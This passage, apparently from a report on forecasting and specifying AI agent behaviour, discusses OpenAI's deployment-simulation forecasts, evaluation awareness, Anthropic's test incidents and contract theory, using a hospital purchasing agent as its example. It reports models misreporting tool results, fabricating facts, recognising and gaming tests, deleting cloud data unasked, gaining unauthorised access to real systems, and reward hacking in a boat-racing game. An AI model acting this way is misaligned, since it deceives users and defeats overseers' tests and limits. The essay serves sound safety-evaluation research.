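In the first row, the simulation correctly predicted that the model would misreport the results of its tools about three times as often as before. The last row covers *calculator hacking*, which means using a web browser to do a sum while pretending to have searched for information. There the simulation was wrong by a factor of 21, while assuming the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

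Over all 20 categories, the simulation beat the old rate in 11 and lost in nine. Williams and colleagues had chosen a scoring rule in advance that penalises a forecast p according to how improbable it made the observed frequency q:

penalty = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

The study found no overall advantage for the simulation, whose average penalty was not lower than that of the old rates (p = 0.66). The penalty rule gives more weight to common behaviours, so a forecast 2.5 times too low for false claims presented as fact added more to the simulation's penalty than a 21-fold error on calculator hacking. A hospital would want a different weighting, since one disastrous contract a year can matter more than a hundred clumsy emails.

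The researchers attribute the null result partly to how little many rates changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation had a smaller error than the old rate in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of the other 9. But this comparison favours the simulation, because it selects categories after the fact, and in each of them the old rate is wrong by at least 1.5-fold by definition. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change this much, though the simulation may help to identify them, as it did with lying about tools.

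Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Later they found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler forecasts, both of which had made the simulation look better. None of the three versions showed a significant advantage over the old rates. The advantage over the difficult prompts had a p-value of 0.13 in the first version, 0.006 in the second and 0.047 after the corrections. The researchers say the last result should not count as confirmation.

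### An unrealistic environment and changed conversations

Such a forecast can fail because the simulated conditions differ from real ones, or because people talk to the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by simulating GPT-5.4 after its release on conversations people had with it. If a behaviour's rate in that simulation differs from its real rate, the simulated environment must be the cause, since the conversations are the same. Comparing that simulation with one run on older conversations shows how much the change in conversations matters.

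The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose a simulation on old conversations gives 10 cases per 100,000, one on new conversations gives 20, and the true rate is 16. The change in conversations made the forecast too low by a factor of 2, and the environment made it too high by a factor of 1.25, so overall the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.6.

The researchers expected changes in conversations to matter more than they did. With a perfectly realistic environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment alone accounted for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was that they had generated the simulated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed.

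The study's most encouraging result for the hospital is the small effect of changed conversations. A new version of a chatbot apparently doesn't much change what people ask, at least within the first few weeks. Suppliers' agents might change their behaviour more, because they gain by adapting, whereas most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe do not.

Conversations also vary over time. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more between weeks of a single release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. The researchers concluded that the most recent conversations might give better forecasts than a long historical sample. A hospital that relied on recent conversations in October would be testing its agent for winter on late-summer requests, so it might do better to include last winter's records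 as well.

OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), predicting from simulations that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much disallowed content on average as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies. The simulation had also become more realistic. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error for disallowed content was 1.2-fold. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation so much. Step five makes the forecast refutable, but it works only if the developer keeps the old measuring procedure long enough to use it again.

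### Models that recognise a test

Forecasts from tests assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This assumption can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Suppose the purchasing agent accepts an improper gift from a supplier 5 per cent of the time when it believes the offer is real, and never when it believes the offer is a test. If it recognised all of 3,000 trials as tests, it would accept no gifts, and the hospital would estimate a rate below one in a thousand when the true rate is 5 per cent. More trials of the same kind would make the hospital more confident in the wrong estimate.

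OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests of models. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", their term for any thoughts about how somebody might grade or monitor it.

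| | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated from real conversations | 5.1% | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | within a factor of 2.6 of real use |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests were recognisable as tests from details such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a certain file name. The hospital's own trials might also be recognisable if every trial supplier had a made-up name and no order history. Old conversations contain far fewer such clues because real people wrote them.

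The first column measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it was thinking about tests while it worked. The other two columns depend on what the model writes down. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models also suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. This seems to happen in real use too, so a simulation without such problems can produce too little suspicion.

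The problem has grown with newer models. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, found awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples when Astra reasoned at length, according to the trade publication Forkast. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned.

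OpenAI also ran Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. It reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, and mentions evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results. Tasks from real work should look less like tests than invented ones do, but how well the lower rate predicts behaviour in real use still depends on how often Astra took the simulated tasks for tests.

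Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than that of earlier models, as Transformer notes, and this could distort a forecast even if behaviour stayed the same. For example, the graders record a fabricated fact only if the model's written reasoning indicates that it knows the claim is false. If a newer model stopped writing down such thoughts, the recorded rate would fall even if it fabricated facts just as often. Williams and colleagues list this dependence on readable reasoning among the method's limitations.

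### Simulated tools and public conversations

Replaying a conversation is easy if the model only has to write a reply, but an agent also acts, and its next step depends on what its tools return. The hospital can't recreate every supplier's website as it was last March. It could let the new agent place orders on the live system, but the test might then cause the harm it was meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to agents built on GPT-5.4, and used GPT-5.5 as the new model. The simulator could consult four things:

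- the original run, so that an identical request to a tool could get an identical answer
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past requests to tools and the responses
- read-only access to network services

They then showed a judge, built on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulation for the real continuation 11.6 per cent of the time with none of these aids and 49.5 per cent of the time with all four, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A person or a different model might still notice differences, because the researchers had alternated between developing this judge and developing the simulator. OpenAI reports a figure of 42 per cent for a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol.

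These simulations look realistic, and some evidence suggests they also forecast behaviour. OpenAI used simulated coding tasks to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than the old model. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. However, some of the tasks came from staff who were already using an almost finished version of Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the old model's record.

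The first of the four aids, the original run, has a serious weakness for purchasing. Williams and colleagues note that it helps less when the new model takes a very different path. If last year's agent accepted a 5 per cent discount and the new one asks for 15, the record doesn't show how the supplier would have replied. The simulator has to invent the reply, and from then on the hospital is testing its agent against supplier behaviour generated by a language model.

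Outside evaluators can't see private conversations at all, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 released with users' consent. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also correct about which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the graders couldn't see the model's reasoning, as outsiders usually can't, the average error for dishonesty and similar categories was 3.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold, but this difference could be due to chance.

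That is a respectable result for conversations at least a year old with much weaker models. Outsiders can use such forecasts as a rough check on a developer's claims about a chatbot, though only OpenAI's staff could compare them with its private data. WildChat would be less useful to a hospital, because ordinary chats are unlikely to include many negotiations over infusion pumps.

### Behaviour that old records do not show

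The main study, by Williams and colleagues, leaves out most of the settings in which an agent like the hospital's would work. It excluded business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software that uses OpenAI's models. It used only conversations whose users allowed OpenAI to learn from them. The error rates above therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use. The work on coding agents comes closer to the hospital's case, but it took place inside one company whose staff build such systems.

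OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Extreme-value extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues might extend the method to somewhat rarer behaviours.

Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet are harder to find than known ones. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and found no new kind. They assumed that the audit would notice any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would occur about 20 times in a sample of that size, with only about a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If the assumption holds, the audit could rule out new behaviours above that rate. The evidence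 for the assumption is weak. A retrospective trial found that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

The method also replaces only one reply. The earlier turns come from a conversation with the old model, and the new model's reply never affects later turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. That result is plausible for short chats, but much less so for an agent that works on one task for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from those failures.

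This limitation is worse for agents with long memories. Suppose the hospital replays last year's requests with a new model and gives it the notes the old model had written by the time of each request. The new model might have recorded different things about the same suppliers, and by November it would be working from its own notes. Replaying one reply at a time could show how likely a new agent is to grant a first unjustified refund, as in Shao and colleagues' customer-service experiment, but not what it would do fifty customers later.

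The hospital could instead run the new agent through a whole simulated year and let it keep its own notes. A simulator would have to produce every supplier's response, and small errors in those responses could accumulate in the agent's memory. This might still be the best test available for an adaptive agent, but the accuracy OpenAI measured for single replies would not apply to it.

Some uses have no earlier record. If the hospital lets its agent lease scanners for the first time, last year's glove orders contain no leases to replay. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Both problems limit the method most when a forecast would be most useful, because a principal usually adopts a more capable agent to give it new work.

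### When developers are wrong about the context

Replaying old records works only if somebody knows which situation the agent is in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that a developer can lack this knowledge even in its own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that provided the test environment knew this was false, and Anthropic later attributed the error to a misconfiguration in that environment.

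Anthropic had trained the models and written the instructions, but it was still wrong about the deployment context. A hospital could make the same mistake when testing a new purchasing agent on what its staff believe is a disconnected copy of the ordering system. The agent could place real orders, and staff might not notice until a delivery arrives.

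## How can behaviour be specified for situations nobody foresaw?

Tests and replayed records cover only situations that somebody can reproduce. In all other situations, the hospital depends on the agent's specification, but the people who wrote it didn't know what would happen in the next year either. Contracts also fail to cover unforeseen situations, and economists and lawyers have studied for decades how people manage despite these gaps.

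### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

A complete contract would specify what each side must do and receive in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise is incomplete, though it looks complete, because the parties are unlikely to intend delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

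The parties to a contract may not have thought of a hurricane, or they may have stopped looking for such cases. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) argues that people stop looking because thinking about these cases takes time and effort. Other gaps are deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons why a reward function differs from what its designer wants. The last column of this table applies these reasons to the hospital.

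| Why a contract has gaps | Parallel in a reward function | Possible case at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | Side effects that the designer did not consider | Cheap bulk deliveries block a fire exit |
| Drafting costs too much | Engineering costs too much | Staff write no rules for items they buy once a year |
| A court could not verify the facts | No known training method can teach the objective | Nobody can turn "fair to small suppliers" into a score |
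| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward | Staff will review the instructions after three months |
| A court will fill the gap | A third party will fill the gap | A committee will rule on disputed orders |

OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to circle around targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should therefore look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

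When a reward can't cover everything that matters, the best one may leave out things that are easy to measure. Teachers paid by test scores have a reason to neglect creative problem-solving, which the scores don't measure, and mechanics paid for each repair have a reason to invent faults. In both cases, rewarding the measurable task less can produce better work overall. Likewise, a hospital that can measure savings but not the quality of its relations with suppliers might do better to reward savings less.

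An AI agent that pursues its stated reward is in conflict with people once that reward differs from what they want, even if the agent has no other interests. Being able to choose an agent's goal is therefore less of an advantage than it seems over hiring an employee, who has interests of her own.

### Terms that law and custom supply

Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and pays her for each box. The contract doesn't mention vases, but when a vase stands in her path, she walks around it. A robot with the same payment scheme as its reward function would knock the vase over if the shortest path went through it.

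Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to *implied terms*, obligations that law and custom add to the written ones. The worker knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed. The employer knows that she knows this, so he can hire her without listing everything in the room. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI agents should learn to do the same, which would require predicting which actions a community would judge wrong and counting that judgement against those actions.

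They think the agent has to learn how to find out what a community would condemn in the case at hand, because a fixed list of norms would be as impossible to write as a complete contract. For example, the right action changes if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, and changes again if the patients consider the vase sacred. Learning norms differs from learning one person's preferences because norms emerge from the interaction of many people.

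*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the proposal to language models, which learn many norms from their training texts. Those texts are mostly Western, and they can become outdated as norms change. A model trained mainly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic might still treat remote work as unprofessional.

Implied terms seem most useful where a community already has a settled view. Any experienced buyer knows not to accept a supplier's holiday invitation during a tender. But there is hardly any custom yet about how much a purchasing agent may reveal about the hospital's stock to another company's agent to get a better price, so even an agent with perfect knowledge of existing norms would have to guess. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people take unclear cases to courts and lawyers, and they leave open whether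 AI agents will need similar institutions of their own.

### The irrelevance theorem

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) questioned whether people need to describe future situations. Their *irrelevance theorem* states that, under certain conditions, parties who can assign probabilities to their future payoffs do as well as parties who can also describe the situations behind those payoffs, because people can agree on payoffs now and fill in the physical details later.

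In the simplest case, a buyer will need a good that neither side can describe yet. Both know that the right good will be worth $100 to her and that any other will be worth nothing. They can agree that the seller will describe a good when she needs it, and that the buyer will either accept it and pay $100 or reject it and pay nothing. The seller then has an incentive to offer the right good.

In a fuller illustration, Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, lets both sides invest before they trade. Suppose a supplier is to develop a new wound dressing for the hospital. The supplier's research raises the dressing's value to the hospital, *v*. The hospital can develop a coating that lowers the supplier's production cost, *c*. Before delivery, both learn *v* and *c*, but a court can observe neither these nor the investments. With invented figures in thousands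 of dollars, the investments have these effects:

| Supplier's research | Value *v* | Value minus research | Hospital's spending on the coating | Cost *c* | Cost plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 100 | **80** | 10 | 30 | **40** |
| 40 | 110 | 70 | 20 | 25 | 45 |

Together they do best if the supplier spends 20 and the hospital 10, which leaves a joint gain of 80 − 40 = 40. If they could describe the dressing and the coating in advance, they could write both into the contract and add fines for failing to deliver them. Since they can't, they agree on a procedure instead:

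1. The hospital announces the value and the supplier announces its cost.
2. The supplier may challenge the hospital's figure. The hospital then pays the supplier a fine of 50 and chooses between two offers, which the supplier has designed so that an honest hospital would prefer the first.
3. The parties carry out the chosen offer. If the hospital chose the first, the challenge has failed and the supplier pays 100 to an outsider.
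4. If the supplier makes no challenge, the hospital may challenge the supplier's figure in the same way.
5. If nobody makes a challenge, the supplier delivers the dressing at the price *v* + *c* + *k*, where *k* is a number in the contract.

Suppose the true value is 100 and the hospital announces 60 to lower the price. The supplier challenges and offers a choice between no dressing for no money and the dressing for 80. A hospital that valued the dressing at 60 would choose nothing, because it would lose 20 by buying. This hospital gains 20 by buying, so it takes the dressing and reveals that it lied. It has also paid the fine, so it would have done better to tell the truth. The supplier has no reason to challenge an honest figure, because it would collect 50 and then lose 100.

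Once both sides expect honesty, the price formula gives them the right incentives to invest, even though the contract doesn't describe a dressing. The supplier receives *v* + *c* + *k* and pays *c* and its research costs, so it keeps *v* minus research, plus *k*, and therefore spends 20 on research. The hospital receives *v* and pays the price and its own investment, so *v* cancels out. It therefore wants to minimise *c* plus its own investment, and invests 10. With *k* = −60, the price is 70 and each side gains 20.

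Maskin uses this procedure to show that an inability to describe the future can't by itself explain why perfectly rational parties would leave gaps in contracts. He doesn't suggest that anyone follows the procedure in practice.

### Conditions and replies

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Both sides can assign probabilities to their future payoffs.
- Both learn what has happened before they trade.
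- An enforcer can verify afterwards whether a proposed action is possible.
- The parties can commit themselves to the penalties, or they dislike risk.
- The outcome they want doesn't depend on facts that no longer affect either side's preferences once they trade.

Maskin and Tirole illustrate the last condition with a worker who makes a widget, which is blue if she worked hard and red if she didn't. If the parties can foresee the colours, the contract can pay her for a blue widget. If they can't, asking them about payoffs later won't reveal the colour, because it affects neither side's payoff. Her pay then has to depend on the widget's quality, which depends partly on luck. Similarly, if the hospital wants to reward its agent for comparing three offers before buying gloves, it has to think of that sign of careful work in advance, because the price and quality of the gloves may not show whether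 the agent compared offers.

The fourth condition drew an objection. An unsuccessful challenger in step 3 must pay 100 to an outsider, but both parties would rather cancel the contract at that point and split the money. If the hospital expects a share, it may deliberately make a justified challenge fail, so the threat of a challenge no longer keeps it honest. In models published in 1999 by Segal and by Hart and Moore, parties who cannot rule out renegotiation gain nothing from such procedures.

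Maskin and Tirole replied that the contract could rule out a second agreement, for example by entitling whoever reveals a secret one to a large sum from the other side. Maskin also points out that the objection assumes the parties don't mind risk. If the supplier minds risk and the hospital doesn't, the penalty for a failed challenge can be a coin toss that decides which of them pays the other $1 million. The hospital gains nothing on average, so it has no reason to make a justified challenge fail, but the supplier still wants to avoid the gamble. Even if the two sides agree to cancel the toss before it happens, the supplier has to give something up in exchange.

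The theorem can also fail when the parties have different information both at signing and at the time of trade. Their inability to describe situations can then make them worse off. The theorem still holds if both knew the same things when they signed and one side learns something privately afterwards.

In *Undescribable Contingencies*, Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003) model situations that a contract cannot describe, even though everyone knows their probability and consequences. They quote Potter Stewart, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who doubted that he could define hard-core pornography but wrote, "I know it when I see it." In their model, each situation is an endless list of yes-or-no features, and a contract can mention only finitely many of them. Suppose that 30 per cent of situations call for a payment. They construct a case in which the share is still 30 per cent among the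 situations that fit any finite description, so no clause does better than a contract that treats all situations alike.

This result requires an unusual kind of probability. There are only as many situations as whole numbers, and each has probability zero, yet together they have probability one. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that any model meeting their requirements must have such features. With ordinary probabilities, longer descriptions can usually come as close as one likes to the ideal contract. Al-Najjar and colleagues also call their work "orthogonal" to the dispute over the theorem. If such situations exist, a procedure like Maskin's would be the parties' only hope.

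The most basic doubt is whether anyone can forecast payoffs well enough. Maskin himself concedes that this may well be too much to expect of real people, and that limits on human reasoning might explain incomplete contracts better than an inability to describe the future does.

### Whether the hospital meets the conditions

The theorem concerns people and firms, so applying it to an AI agent is an extrapolation. The hospital may come closer to meeting the first condition than one might think. Its managers could reasonably believe there is a 1 per cent annual chance of a $2 million purchasing disaster without knowing what it would be. Insurers make forecasts of this kind.

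The hospital has much less information, because it doesn't know what kind of agent it has when it puts the agent to work. Agents with different goals can pass the same tests, as in the earlier example of the cheapest supplier. If the hospital can't identify the agent's goal, the two sides have unequal information from the start, and the theorem can fail in that case. The agent's notes may also change how it applies its goal, so the hospital would have to forecast that change too.

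The procedure also needs penalties that matter to both sides, and an agent has no money of its own to lose. A developer can train it to avoid a score labelled "fine", but then the hospital has to know whether the training worked, and the procedure was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

The theorem fits the hospital and the firm that sells the agent better, because both can pay fines and estimate what a failure would cost them. But the firm probably knows more about the agent's training when they sign the contract, so the theorem does not guarantee that they can do without descriptions of what might happen. They might still use its main idea and agree on payments for consequences, such as a sum for each day a ward goes without gloves, whatever the cause.

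### Rules, standards and the price of precision

A specification can contain fixed rules, such as "never spend more than $5,000 on one order", and broad standards, such as "take reasonable care". The writer decides in advance what a rule requires, but leaves much of what a standard requires to be decided when somebody applies it to a case.

*Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) analyses when a more precise contract is worth its cost. The parties bear front-end costs, such as drafting, in advance for every distinction in the contract, and back-end costs, such as producing evidence, only for what actually happens. Even small front-end costs limit the number of categories in the best contract, but if there are only back-end costs, even large ones, the best contract is still complete.

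The reason is that the benefits of splitting a category shrink faster than the costs as categories get narrower. Suppose a contract treats all levels of effort within a range of width *t* alike, and the parties consider splitting the range. The benefit is at most proportional to *t*³, because the contract is already nearly right for everyone in the range. The drafting cost is proportional to *t*², because the new clause has to distinguish each level above the split from each level below it. Halving *t* therefore divides the maximum benefit by eight but the cost only by four, so eventually another split costs more than it gains. Back-end costs differ because the contract influences which actions people take, and therefore which distinctions anyone has to prove.

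In this model, the limit on the number of categories doesn't depend on how much is at stake. This may explain why contracts worth billions of dollars still contain phrases such as "best efforts". When the model is applied to procurement, the buyer does best by offering a few tiers of payment for a few tiers of effort.

Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, suggests that AI could make contracts more precise by drafting clauses for rare cases at almost no cost. He doubts that this will be enough, since someone still has to prove a breach, and an AI system's logs or explanations may not satisfy a court. Corrao and colleagues raise a similar problem with Maskin and Tirole's idea of writing contracts in terms of payoffs, which is that a party usually can't prove a breach just by claiming a loss.

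The model assumes that the parties know the full range of possible actions and only have to decide how finely to divide it. A situation that nobody has thought of is a more extreme case, because more spending on drafting won't produce a clause about it. The hospital can still keep good records and have staff judge unusual orders afterwards. That works for an overpriced box of gloves but not for a shortage that has already harmed a patient. Rules therefore seem worth writing for serious, irreversible mistakes that somebody can name in advance.

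### Written specifications for language models

Companies that develop language models also have to choose between rules and standards. Anthropic published the first constitution for its model Claude in 2023 and a new one in January 2026. Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons.

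In the new document, Anthropic explains its reasons at length. *Claude’s new constitution* says that this makes training more likely to produce good values, but also says that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. Where the text is unclear or has a gap, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the whole document most coherent, in light of the reasons given. This resembles how a judge fills a gap in a contract by looking to its purpose. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. A hospital that bought an agent built on a specialised model would have to ask which parts still apply.

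The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the company that builds a product on the model, and then the user's. The model should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. For agents, the document adds an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the subgoals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause, the costs it may incur, and when it has to stop and ask. The hospital can set its own limits in this scope, but it still has to think of them.

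Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested how well such documents determine behaviour in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two legitimate values, such as a business's profit and fairness to its customers. They had twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answer them, scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, and measured how much the scores for each request varied between models. The models disagreed significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

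Models from different companies might disagree because their developers want different things. Comparing five OpenAI models is more informative because one published Model Spec applies to all of them. Where these models disagreed strongly, they were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break the specification. The researchers traced many such cases to principles that contradict each other or allow several readings. Even the three language models that judged compliance agreed with each other only moderately.

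The study searched for hard cases, so these numbers don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary work. Its method could also miss situations in which all models make the same mistake. But the hospital could use the method to test its own instructions with little effort. Staff could give several models the same written instructions and an invented dilemma, then rewrite the instructions where the answers diverge.

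### Asking the principal

When the specification doesn't cover a situation, the agent can also stop and ask a member of staff. The answer supplies the missing information, but asking takes staff time and slows the agent down. If the hospital's agent makes 200 purchases a day and asks about one in ten, staff will spend 100 minutes a day answering at five minutes per question.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's willingness to ask could also be evidence about its goals. When the principal overrules a choice, an agent whose goal differs greatly from the principal's loses more, by its own measure, than one whose goal is nearly the same. An agent that readily asks may therefore be better aligned. They point out that counting questions would be a poor measure, because a strategic agent could ask only where it already agrees with the principal. Such an agent might ask forty questions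 about paper towels and none about heart valves.

They also draw on a model by the economists Aghion and Tirole, in which an employee has less reason to investigate her options if a well-informed boss is likely to overrule her. This may or may not apply to AI agents. If it does, an agent that expects staff to choose the supplier anyway might search less thoroughly for good ones.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

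The remaining approach changes how the agent reads its own instructions. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed it in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Instead of taking the stated reward as the goal, the agent treats it as evidence of the goal, produced by a designer who had particular situations in mind. By Bayes' rule,

P(true goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true goal) × P(true goal)

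The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle factor is the probability that a designer with that true goal would have written this reward. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce behaviour serving their true goal in the training environment, and it assumes nothing about how the reward works elsewhere.

In the paper's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferably on dirt paths rather than across grass. She writes a reward for dirt, grass and the target. The robot then works in a place that also has lava, which she never considered. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight through the lava, because the reward includes no penalty for it.

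With inverse reward design, the robot infers which true goals would have led the designer to write this reward. Because there was no lava in training, the reward fits a goal that makes lava disastrous as well as one that makes it harmless, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as before. It then goes around the lava, because that route does reasonably well even under the worst of the plausible goals. In the simulations, robots that planned this way entered the lava far less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they received raw sensor readings instead of terrain labels.

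The drawback of such caution is that the robot would also avoid a new bridge, for the same reason that it avoids lava. These were also small simulated worlds with a reward made of a few numbers, so the results are weak evidence of how a language model would treat a page of written instructions.

### An offer to swap

Suppose another hospital's agent offers the purchasing agent a trade late one evening, and the offer expires at midnight. The purchasing agent's hospital would receive gloves that cost $8,000 to buy and give up its place in a manufacturer's queue for ventilator filters in January. The people who wrote the purchasing agent's instructions didn't think of barter, and told it only to minimise the price per item, stay below the spending limit and order from approved suppliers.

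The fixed rules don't stop the swap. The price is zero, so it looks like the best deal of the year and uses none of the spending limit. The ordering program would block an order from an unapproved supplier, but the agent can give up a place in a queue by sending a message. The hospital could have banned all agreements outside the ordering program, which would have prevented this swap along with any good ones. (Whether an accepted swap would bind the hospital is a separate legal question.)

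A standard such as "act as a careful hospital buyer would" fits the situation better. A careful buyer would know that hospitals help each other in shortages, and that she shouldn't trade away ventilator supplies without consulting the clinicians. But the standard gives conflicting guidance here, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that different models might resolve such conflicts differently.

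Inverse reward design would have the agent ask why the hospital wrote "minimise the price". Suppose the agent considers two goals equally likely: the hospital cares only about money, or it also values the place in the queue at $30,000. No earlier purchase involved a queue, so the hospital would have written the same instruction under either goal, and the two remain equally likely.

| | Only money matters | The place is worth $30,000 | Average |
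|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $8,000 | −$22,000 | −$7,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ask first, then do what staff say | $8,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

Asking is the best choice if it costs less than $4,000 in staff time and somebody answers before midnight. If nobody answers by then, the agent should refuse. An agent that took its instruction literally would consider only the first column, where asking gains nothing, so it would accept immediately.

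The agent can make this comparison only if it notices that the place in the queue might matter. In the robot's simulation, lava produced sensor readings unlike anything in training, but a message offering gloves at a price of zero may look like an ordinary offer with an unusually good price.

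## What can replace a single approval when the agent keeps changing?

When the hospital approves its purchasing agent in January, it approves a particular set of weights, an almost empty memory and a written specification. By the evening of the swap offer, the agent has months of notes and perhaps a newer model, so the hospital is no longer running the agent it tested in January. The hospital can check the agent again after every change, look for guarantees that hold whatever data arrive, or decide in advance which changes it will accept.

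### Checking again after every change

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon developed a way to repeatedly check agents whose plans are *finite-state machines*. Such a plan lists a limited number of states, the actions allowed in each, and the state each action leads to. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. Gordon thought this law was too general to implement directly and wanted exact rules instead, such as never deleting a user's file.

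Her agents go through a cycle:

1. Before release, a program called a model checker searches every state that the plan can reach for a violation of the rules.
2. The agent starts work and changes its plan when circumstances change.
3. The model checker searches the new plan.
4. If it finds a violation, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan, using the offending sequence of actions as a guide.

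Gordon left methods of repair to later work and concentrated on making step 3 fast. A much simplified purchasing agent shows how the checks work:

| State | Allowed action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Wait | Idle |
| Idle | Take a request | Comparing |
| Comparing | Ask another supplier | Comparing |
| Comparing | Place an order | Delivery due |
| Delivery due | Check the delivery | Idle |

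The hospital requires that the agent never pay in advance and that it eventually check the delivery after every order. The plan passes because it contains no advance payment and the agent's only possible next step after placing an order is to check the delivery.

Suppose the agent learns that some suppliers give a discount for advance payment, and adds "pay in advance" to the "Comparing" state. The model checker finds a two-step violation (take a request, pay in advance), and the agent has to drop the change. Later it adds "send a reminder" to the "Delivery due" state, leading back to the same state. This seemingly harmless change breaks the second rule, because the plan now allows the agent to send reminders forever and never check the delivery. The agent could repair the plan by making the reminder lead to a new state where checking the delivery is the only allowed action.

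Some changes need no new check at all. If the agent stops asking for extra quotes, every sequence of actions it can still carry out was already possible before, so a rule that held for all the old sequences holds for the remaining ones. Gordon proved which kinds of change are safe in this sense for a single plan:

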